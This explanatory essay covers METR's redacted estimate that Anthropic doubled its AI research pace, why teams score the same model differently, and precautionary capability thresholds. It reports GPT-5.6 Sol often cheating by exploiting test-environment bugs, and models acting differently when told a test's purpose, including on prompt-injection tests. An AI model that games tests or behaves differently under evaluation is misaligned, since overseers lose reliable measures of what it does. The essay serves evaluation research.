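Alongside its review of Anthropic's August report, METR published its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers had to decide how far to trust a conclusion they couldn't check. Some began to expect advanced AI much sooner, some barely changed their forecasts, and a few thought METR had probably misjudged the cause.

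### What METR examined and found

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Donations fund METR, and it took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

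METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a gradable result.

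The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Using this index, METR estimated the acceleration since October 2025 at about 1.9. Brinsa points out that the 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable choices, such as a different assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these choices fitted the data about equally well.

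The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said this could be because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, but METR found no obvious bottleneck that would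 prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### What METR could say about the redactions

Anthropic could redact any non-public information without METR's consent. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The withheld material included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it withheld this information because it could help other developers speed up.

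Readers therefore knew that evidence was hidden, roughly what it concerned, and which conclusions relied on it. This is very different from not knowing that anything is missing, as an invented example shows. A reader thinks there is a 20% chance of a serious problem at a developer. If the problem exists, an outside team is certain to find it, but the developer removes such a finding from the team's report half the time. If there is no problem, the developer removes something else, such as a trade secret, 30% of the time. The published report does not mention a problem.

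| What the reader knows | Probability of a problem |
|---|---|
| The report marks every redaction, and there is one | 29% |
| The developer can redact, but the report does not mark where | 11% |
| Nothing about redaction | 0% |

A reader who doesn't know that the developer can remove findings takes the absence of reported problems as proof that there are none. Better reasoning from the same assumptions would not correct this mistake. Aumann's model assumes that people know which states are possible, even if they don't know which one is true, but this reader hasn't considered any state in which the developer deleted a finding.

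METR disclosed that, midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on it. Without this disclosure, few readers would have noticed that the report had no such check.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts, dprkay (2026) pointed to METR's quotation from an Anthropic researcher whose favoured interpretation of the acceleration appears only as "[redacted non-AI factor]". Readers can't tell what the factor is, but they learn that someone with inside knowledge preferred an explanation other than AI.

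People can also ask for evidence once they know it exists. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business and trade committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify and called it "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

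### How far a reader should move

A reader who can't check the evidence can still learn from the conclusion by asking how likely METR would have been to publish it if it were true, and if it were false. Suppose a reader gives a prior of 30% to the claim that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled. The reader thinks METR would publish this conclusion with probability 0.8 if the claim were true and 0.2 if it were false. The posterior is then

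(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63%.

Only the ratio of the two publication probabilities matters. Here it is 4, and it multiplies the odds in favour of the claim. Other degrees of trust give very different results from the same prior:

| Chance of publishing if true | Chance of publishing if false | Ratio | Posterior from a 30% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 89% |
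| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 79% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 63% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 46% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 30% |

Someone who considers METR honest may still use one of the lower ratios. They might think, for example, that benchmark scores exaggerate progress and would have led any careful team to the same answer. The wide range of METR's own alternative estimates, from 1.1 to 2.9, is a reason to take this seriously. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. People are less likely to reach a false conclusion when it goes against their expectations, so this is a reason to use a higher ratio.

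METR's position could also affect its judgement. It acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. But it is hard to say which way this would bias the estimate, because outsiders can't easily tell which answer Anthropic would have preferred. A doubling brings extra obligations under Anthropic's policy, but investors might see it as a commercial advantage.

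Suppose a trusting reader assigns the report a likelihood ratio of 9 and a sceptical reader assigns it 1.3. If both start at 30%, they end at 79% and 36%. When they share these numbers and explain how they got them, neither has a reason to update, because neither has seen anything the other hasn't. Their posteriors can become common knowledge and still differ by 43 points.

This does not contradict Aumann's theorem. As in the invented example about the staff survey, the two readers start at the same figure but have different priors, here because they expected different things of METR. If their trust in METR came from evidence, the exchange could bring them closer. For instance, if the sceptical reader had watched METR get an earlier estimate badly wrong, the trusting reader could infer from the other's 36% that there was a reason for doubt, and would move towards that figure.

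Readers who trust METR equally can also end up further apart than they began. With a likelihood ratio of 4, a prior of 10% rises to 31% and a prior of 60% rises to 86%, so the gap between them grows from 50 percentage points to 55.

Anthropic's agreement with METR should add little to these figures, because the two organisations relied largely on the same internal data and a flaw in that data would have misled both. If they were bound to agree, the reader should stay at 63%. A reader who treated the agreement as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would instead go from 63% to 87%.

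METR's claims do not all deserve the same trust. Outsiders can compare the claim about pace with the benchmark scores, but the 80% attributed to AI is a guess, and Anthropic redacted most of the basis for it. A reader might be 80% confident that the pace has doubled and, if it has, 60% confident that AI is the main cause. This gives a 48% probability that the pace has doubled mainly because of AI.

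News coverage made the distinction easy to miss. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, said Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before, but left out the restriction to well-specified tasks.

### Readers who accepted the conclusion

Cotra, who did not work on her METR colleagues' project or see the unredacted report, called the published version the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. On 6 November, four days before Anthropic declared that it had crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, she wrote that it already seemed to have done so, based on her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy. Her colleagues thought the company had probably not crossed the threshold by 15 July, which is compatible with her view because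 she was judging a date almost four months later.

The public benchmark figure could not have established a crossing by itself, since 1.9 is below 2. Cotra also had METR's overall judgement of "around twice", and she argued that it fitted what Anthropic's staff said about their own work. As research speeds up, the easier discoveries run out sooner, so AI has to help researchers increasingly to sustain the faster pace. She estimated that it might now have to make them about ten times as productive. In informal Slack polls, staff put the speed-up from their best internal model at about twelve times on average. The match is suggestive, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra's figure could be far too high or too low.

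The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for a scenario called *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts on 10 November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if METR was right, AI was already speeding up progress by about 1.7 times, which put the world five months ahead of the scenario. They forecast when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Previously, even the member who expected this soonest had given it only a 50% chance before 2029. Now all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

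Anyone who relies on such a forecast has to allow for the chance that METR was wrong. Suppose a reader would give this milestone a 70% chance of arriving in 2027 if METR is right and 20% if METR is wrong. If the reader is 63% confident that METR is right, their forecast should be about 52%.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, listed the redactions, the limited access and the estimated 1.4-times speed-up for all developers, but still found the central result significant. His doubts mostly concern the size of the acceleration, and even a 1.4-times speed-up would matter to someone who had expected none.

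Mowshowitz also accepted the conclusion but changed his views only slightly. People inside the companies had been saying for some time that their private information pointed to rapid progress, and he asked why others had not already believed them. About six weeks earlier, the system card for another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz concluded that anyone who changed their views a lot in response to METR must have made a mistake before.

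He has a point by the logic of Aumann's theorem, provided that outsiders share the insiders' prior and believe what they say. But the insiders work for companies that gain from seeming to be ahead, and an outsider could reasonably give their statements little weight. METR has no such stake, so its report could justify a large update even for someone who had made no earlier mistake.

For example, two hypothetical readers both start at 30%. The first trusts the companies' statements and applies a ratio of 4 to them, while the second applies only 1.2. When METR's report appears, the first reader expects it to repeat much of what the companies had said, and so applies a ratio of 1.5. The second applies 4.

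| | Trusts the companies | Doubts the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Before the companies' statements | 30% | 30% |
| After the companies' statements | 63% | 34% |
| After METR's report | 72% | 67% |

METR's report moves one of them by 9 points and the other by 33, and afterwards they nearly agree. So we can't tell much about what someone now believes from how strongly they reacted to a report. Mowshowitz made "minor updates" and Cotra made her most important update in years, but they may have ended up with similar opinions.

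### Readers who doubted the cause

The most developed objection, made by a pseudonymous LessWrong author in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, accepts that Anthropic's models are improving faster but disputes why. On the public version of the Epoch index, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. This was around the time reasoning models appeared, which developers train with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change that year but sped up similarly in late 2025. nostalgebraist asks why this should not be the same speed-up from reinforcement learning, arriving later.

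Nobody attributed OpenAI's change to AI helping with research, because the coding agents of 2024 were not good enough. If the objection is right, two companies have each sped up once, at different times, rather than the leading edge of the whole field speeding up twice. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this account, since OpenAI's faster progress would already have steepened the earlier trend, making any increase after October 2025 smaller by comparison.

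METR's position is partly compatible with this. It also thought factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI only by October 2026. The disagreement is about whether Anthropic could have kept up the faster pace without AI's help. OpenAI's trend stayed roughly straight after it steepened, so a faster pace can last for some time without AI doing much of the research. METR's later data from unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump, but both explanations predict a lasting change, so the data can't be used to distinguish between them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that might, so on this question outsiders can rely on little besides METR's word and the fact that Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's share.

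dprkay's doubts were about timing. After having Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's public graph in several ways, dprkay found that the data also fitted a jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by improvement at about 1.6 or 1.7 times the earlier rate. dprkay's tentative conclusion was that the pace had indeed about doubled by the autumn but had been nearer 1.5 times for much of 2026. That would make Anthropic's "not yet" in July and METR's "around twice" in October both correct. dprkay also listed reasons why the whole pattern might mislead, including hiring, large error bars and the tendency of benchmark designers to react to the latest models.

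METR later released evidence on how far the result extends beyond well-specified tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported on 20 November that METR had tested models on work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that they fell short on open-ended tasks. These results measure how good the models are, not how fast they are improving, so they don't contradict the doubling. But Anthropic's threshold concerns overall capabilities, so someone who thinks judgement is improving more slowly than coding has a reason to put the overall acceleration below 2.

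In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards AI soon automating AI research completely, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. He breaks the feedback loop into three steps: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models.

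Davidson now thought the link from better models to labour was much stronger than before. But he updated only slightly on the link from labour to total effort, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. If one person quoted only his "strong" update and another quoted only his "moderate" one, they would seem to disagree about his reaction, but they would be describing his answers to different questions.

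His analysis also applies to people who doubt that AI caused the acceleration. If new training methods made Anthropic's models improve faster, then a given amount of research effort produced more progress than people had thought, which strengthens the last step of the loop. In Davidson's view, anyone who accepts that progress has sped up must raise their estimate of at least one of the three.

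## When two teams score the same model differently

METR and Anthropic drew largely on the same internal data when they judged how fast Anthropic's research was moving. Evaluation teams more often run their own tests, and their choices about tools, attempts and scoring can produce very different results for the same model. Teams disagree in Aumann's sense only if they give different probabilities to the same event. Different scores alone don't meet that condition, since everyone can accept that a model scored 0.21 in one team's test and 0.51 in another's.

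### What testers give the model to work with

Anthropic and METR both tested Claude Sonnet 3.6, an Anthropic model from 2024, on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR built. A model scores 0 if it doesn't improve on the starting code and 1 if it matches an expert's reference solution. According to AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, the model scored 0.51 in METR's test and 0.21 in Anthropic's.

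Anthropic's next model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 in Anthropic's test, 0.03 more than the older model scored in the same test. The two teams' results for the older model differed by ten times that much, so comparing the new model's 0.24 with METR's 0.51 for the older one would wrongly suggest that Anthropic's models had become much worse. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's but did not explain why. AI Lab Watch assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was weaker.

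If so, METR's result is better evidence of what Sonnet 3.6 could do. A model may fail at a research task it is capable of because testers gave it poor tools or too little time, but it will rarely succeed at one that is beyond it. Anthropic could therefore accept both scores and conclude that the model could score at least 0.51.

A low score can be misleading. Meta argued from its cyber test results that a model lacked dangerous cyber capabilities, but when other researchers reran the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. AI Lab Watch thinks Meta's conclusion was right, even though its tests did not support it.

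An invented example shows how much the quality of the elicitation matters to a reader. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of possessing some cyber ability. If the ability exists, a well-run test finds it 90% of the time and a badly run test 30% of the time. Neither test ever finds an ability that isn't there. If the model fails the well-run test, the probability that it has the ability drops to

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7), or about 4%.

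After the model fails the badly run test, the probability is still 23%. A reader who learns only that the model failed, and thinks the two kinds of test were equally likely, should put it at about 15%.

Elicitation still makes a large difference in 2026. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described tests of GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of puzzle games. OpenAI replaced the official testing software with its own, which let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense its record of a long game. In one game, no leading model had passed the first level with the official software, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six with OpenAI's. These puzzles do not test for dangerous abilities, but teams that test for those have to make the same choices about software.

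### One attempt or ten

Suppose a model has a 15% chance of succeeding on each attempt at a task, independently of its other attempts. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, so at least one succeeds about 80% of the time. Two teams could both be right if one reported the 15% success rate for a single attempt and the other reported the 80% chance of at least one success in ten.

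Google DeepMind has published results of both kinds. According to AI Lab Watch, DeepMind first gave a model one attempt at its only test of AI research ability, and the model scored about 0.15. DeepMind later recalculated the score to allow several attempts, which raised it to about 0.72. The formula above is for success rates, so it doesn't apply directly to these scores, but keeping the best of several results raises a score in much the same way.

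Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. It reasoned that if a model passes 10% of the time, someone can probably improve it easily to pass much more often. A model with a 10% success rate would meet this standard about 65% of the time. But by 2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI were allowing only one attempt on AI research tasks.

The more useful figure depends on whether the person using the model can recognise a success. A programmer can run ten versions of a program and keep one that works, so the 80% figure is closer to the programmer's chance of success. A novice who receives ten sets of laboratory instructions and can't tell which are right still has a 15% chance of picking a correct set.

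Readers can't convert one figure into the other unless they know how the successes are spread across tasks. All three of the models below succeed on 15% of single attempts:

| Chance of success on each task | One attempt | At least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 15% on every task | 15% | 80% |
| 30% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest | 15% | 49% |
| 100% on 15% of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 15% | 15% |

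Extra attempts don't raise the last model's score, because it solves the same tasks every time. If a team published the result of every attempt on every task, readers could calculate whichever figure they needed.

### Three scores from the same data

A single team can get very different scores from one set of results. In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of software task that the model completes half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a human expert.

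GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task did not allow. METR detected this more often than with any other public model it had tested using the same software. Its estimate depended on how it scored these attempts:

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
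| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

Counting cheating as failure measures how well the model does by permitted means, but it may underestimate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. If cheating counts as success, the score measures how often the model gets a result that the scoring system accepts, whether or not it did the work. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

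If one team had published only the lowest estimate and another only the highest, they would have seemed to disagree by a factor of more than 20, even with identical data. METR published all three estimates and considered none of them robust. It concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, relying on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

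Changing the test may matter less. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models using new tasks and new testing software. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals.

Without such intervals, readers may mistake a chance difference in scores for a real disagreement. Suppose two teams each ask a model 100 questions drawn at random from the same large pool, and the model can correctly answer half the questions in the pool. The teams' scores will differ by ten points or more nearly one time in five.

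### Telling the model what the test is for

OpenAI found in 2026 that scores can also depend on what testers tell the model about a test's purpose. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied how models respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles they come across during long tasks. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective and naming an incorrect one both changed the success rate substantially, but in opposite directions.

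SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent* reports that GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 92% of the time when researchers told it the test checked whether it respected warnings. It succeeded 18% of the time when they told it the same test checked for resistance to prompt injection, meaning malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads.

The experiment measured what the model tends to do, whereas a dangerous-capability evaluation measures what it can do. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) draws the same distinction. A capability score might therefore change by much less than 74 points. Still, a model that misunderstands what counts as success can fail at something it is able to do, and readers won't notice the cause unless the testers publish their instructions.

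Neither 92% nor 18% measures how often the model respects warnings in ordinary use. Hsu and Arnesen compared tests with similar real situations and found that all six models they studied did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. Two teams that wanted to predict ordinary behaviour would be judging the same event, and each would need to know how the other had described the test.

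### What three reports left out

Readers of developers' reports have often lacked such details. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined reports from spring 2025 on OpenAI's o3, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. These were among the most detailed reports of their time. All three included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which models troubleshoot problems in laboratory protocols, but the developers ran and reported it differently:

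| | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model had to choose | One correct answer | One correct answer | All the correct answers |
| Confidence intervals | No | Yes | No |
| Human scores for comparison | Yes | No | Yes |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so readers can't compare any two of the three scores with full confidence.

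The answer format affects the score. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) asks readers to name the capital of Laos, then asks again with four cities to choose from, three of which are London, Paris and Rome. Many people who couldn't answer the first time will now pick Vientiane. Guessing also raises scores, since someone who knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options will score about 55%.

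In OpenAI's report, o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test when choosing a single answer. A reader could have concluded that OpenAI's models had not improved at virology. SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the test, later gave both models a harder format that required them to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The scores on the easier format may have been close to the highest it could usefully measure, which would have hidden the improvement. OpenAI stated which format it had used, but it could not have warned readers that this departed from the recommended method, because SecureBio had not yet published one.

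Comparisons with people can also be skewed by differences between test versions. When Reed and colleagues added human scores to Google DeepMind's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the others. But the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than the model had, so that comparison favours the model.

Reed and colleagues checked each report against STREAM, a list of what developers should report about chemical and biological tests. Of the 23 requirements they counted, eight had been fully met by at least one developer on at least one test, eight more had been only partly met, and seven hadn't been met by any developer. No report gave an example question, fully described its elicitation or stated concretely which results would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, described one private test only as 33 questions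 about biological weapons and the steps in making them, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions asked for isolated facts or for detailed planning.

These reports are now more than a year old, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was already improving. However, better descriptions of a test do not settle how cautious a company should be when deciding from the results whether a model has crossed a biological threshold.

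### Different questions or different evidence

Conflicting scores have two possible explanations, and the remedy depends on which is right. One is that the teams are judging different events. For example, one team may report that a model solves a task in 15% of single attempts, while another reports that it succeeds at least once in ten attempts 80% of the time. These are different events, so Aumann's theorem does not apply, and each team can accept the other's figure without changing its own.

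But suppose both teams use their results to judge whether the model can help a novice make a biological weapon. They are now judging the same event, and each has private information from its own test. Fuller reports would let each team use the other's evidence too.

In the invented cyber example, suppose one team runs its test badly, finds nothing, and puts the chance that the model has the ability at 23%. Another team runs its test well and finds the ability, so it is certain the model has it. The first team will become certain too if it reads a full report of the successful test. But if it hears only that the model passed, it may suspect that the model cheated, and the disagreement may continue.

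Batalis proposes asking what an evaluation measured and what claims that supports. She points out that if a model can spot mistakes that testers have planted in published protocols, this does not directly show that it could help someone whose experiment has failed. Two teams might each test a different one of these abilities, call it troubleshooting, and get different results. They do not disagree if each claims only what it measured, but if both draw conclusions about helping real users, they need to compare how well each test predicts that.

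Most of the details that would help readers do this are on the STREAM list:

| Reported detail | What readers can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Model version and active safeguards | Whether the teams tested the same thing |
| Question format | Whether one test was easier |
| Number of questions and runs | How far chance could explain the gap |
| Result of every attempt | What each team would have reported under the other's scoring rule |
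| Prompts, tools and time allowed | Whether a low score could be due to weak elicitation |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion | Whether the teams use different decision rules |

STREAM asks only for summary statistics and the number of runs, not the result of every attempt. It matters which version of a model was tested, because developers often have more than one. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version. If one team tests a model with safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests, and another tests it without them, they may get opposite results. The first team measures what an ordinary user can obtain, and the second measures what the model could do if someone got past the safeguards.

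Developers have good reason to keep some of these details private, since prompts and tools that bring out a dangerous ability could help an attacker. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers give the full details to an independent third party, who can then confirm publicly that the elicitation followed best practice. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, hoping to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. This access could settle a dispute between Anthropic and METR that came from private test results, but everyone else would still have to trust METR's account, as they did with its redacted assessment of Anthropic's research.

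Fuller reporting won't remove every difference of interpretation. STREAM asks developers to describe any notable disagreements about what their results mean, and Reed and colleagues also disagreed over some of their scores. For most of the tests, two of them independently judged how well the developer had met each requirement, using the same published report and detailed scoring guide. All three then discussed the differences, resolved most of them, and voted on the few that remained.

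## Thresholds declared because danger could not be ruled out

Even if two teams agreed on what every test result meant, they would still have to decide how much doubt to tolerate before applying stronger safeguards. Between May 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released three models under safeguards designed for dangerous models, though neither company had concluded that its models were dangerous. Google DeepMind had a similar doubt about one of its models but later decided that the model had not reached the threshold.

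### Three precautionary decisions

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which are for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons such as bioweapons. In the model's system card, Anthropic wrote that it "could not conclusively rule out" this ability.

The wording reflects the kind of tests Anthropic mostly ran, which it calls rule-out evaluations. A low score shows that a model lacks an ability, but a high score doesn't show that the model has it. To show that, Anthropic needs harder tests, usually trials with people.

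In one such trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had judged that an increase of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and that five times or more would add significant risk. The result was below 2.8, but too close to it for Anthropic to rule the ability out. That was reasonable with groups this small, since the ratio would have been about 2.9 if the internet group had averaged 22% instead of 25%.

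The other evidence was mixed. The model beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, short of Anthropic's threshold of 27. It scored 0.83 on one long virology task, just above the 0.8 Anthropic had set for concluding that the model had the ability, and 0.72 on another. Everyone in the planning trial made critical errors.

Anthropic's policy at the time required the stronger safeguards if a model reached the threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that in unclear cases the company wanted to "bias towards caution".

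According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after its previous release to apply the safeguards to its next, most advanced model whether or not it turned out to need them, partly to gain practice. Outsiders could therefore infer little about Anthropic's posterior from the safeguards.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. The company treated the model as High in biology although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. SecureBio found that ChatGPT agent performed at about the level of an earlier model, o3, except on tasks that involved gathering many sources. It got four of ten hard questions of that kind right, while o3 averaged 1.5. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* also judged the new model similar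 to o3.

A small improvement can change a verdict if the older model was just below the cut-off. OpenAI described its previous models as "already on the cusp", and argued that a series of minor gains could take a model over the cut-off. If it had put o3 at 9% and ChatGPT agent at 11%, a cut-off of 10% would have separated them. OpenAI's Boaz Barak said in a statement reported by Fortune (2025) that he couldn't be sure the model was dangerous, but that releasing it without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

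In February 2026, OpenAI used the same reasoning in cybersecurity. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that the company "cannot rule out the possibility" that this coding model reached the High threshold. OpenAI considers passing three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for a model to count as High. Earlier models had failed at least one. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, and completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. However, it solved none of the challenges in the security firm Irregular's separate benchmark, which tests multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints.

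Passing a necessary test may leave a team far from convinced. Suppose a team gives a model a 10% chance of having a dangerous ability, a model with the ability always passes, and a model without it passes half the time. A failure brings the probability down to 0, while a pass raises it only to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18%.

A team that puts the probability at 18% can't rule the ability out, but still thinks it unlikely. This uncertainty is easily lost when people repeat the verdict. For example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced GPT-5.3-Codex as "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

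### Google DeepMind's different verdict

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that the company initially could not rule out that an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the level for biological and similar weapons. After further analysis, the company concluded that it had not. In November 2025, when OpenAI was treating its GPT-5 models as High in biology, Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the level either.

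The companies' stated rules for handling doubt do not explain the difference, because Google DeepMind also allows a safety margin for uncertainty and applies safeguards when it cannot rule out that a model has reached a capability level. But Google DeepMind was judging a different event from OpenAI, so Premise 1 of Aumann's theorem fails here. Its threshold, unlike OpenAI's, depends on additional expected harm, and so also on how likely people with low or moderate resources are to try to cause that harm and succeed. Google DeepMind (2025) had sharpened its definitions that September to pick out the most critical threats.

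Google DeepMind's testers found that Gemini 3 Pro saved time but rarely gave instructions that were both new and detailed enough to act on. In cybersecurity, the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set and none of 13 in a newer one. This result triggered an early warning but did not reach the critical level.

The companies' actions differed less than their verdicts. Google DeepMind said Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the thresholds in biology or cybersecurity, but it kept safeguards in place for both as a precaution.

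### What happened when novices worked in a laboratory

All these verdicts on biology depend on how much a model helps someone doing physical work, which written tests measure poorly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this. The research organisation Active Site and its partners recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models' safety filters were off, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

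The researchers decided in advance that their main measure would be whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

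Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of people would succeed without AI and 27% with it, but far fewer did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks after the fact, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it.

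A reader who is not worried can point out that AI did not help more people finish, and that both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. The top of the pooled range is also below the 2.8 that Anthropic had considered acceptable. They might add that the trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

A worried reader can answer that the 2.62 applies to a single task, and that small gains may multiply. Four independent tasks at 1.4 times each would give about 3.8 times overall, although the trial's own modelling gave an estimate of only 1.3 for the three core tasks. Participants also had just four hours of training in using AI, 40% of the AI group never showed an AI model an image of their work, and today's models are much stronger. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case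 estimate.

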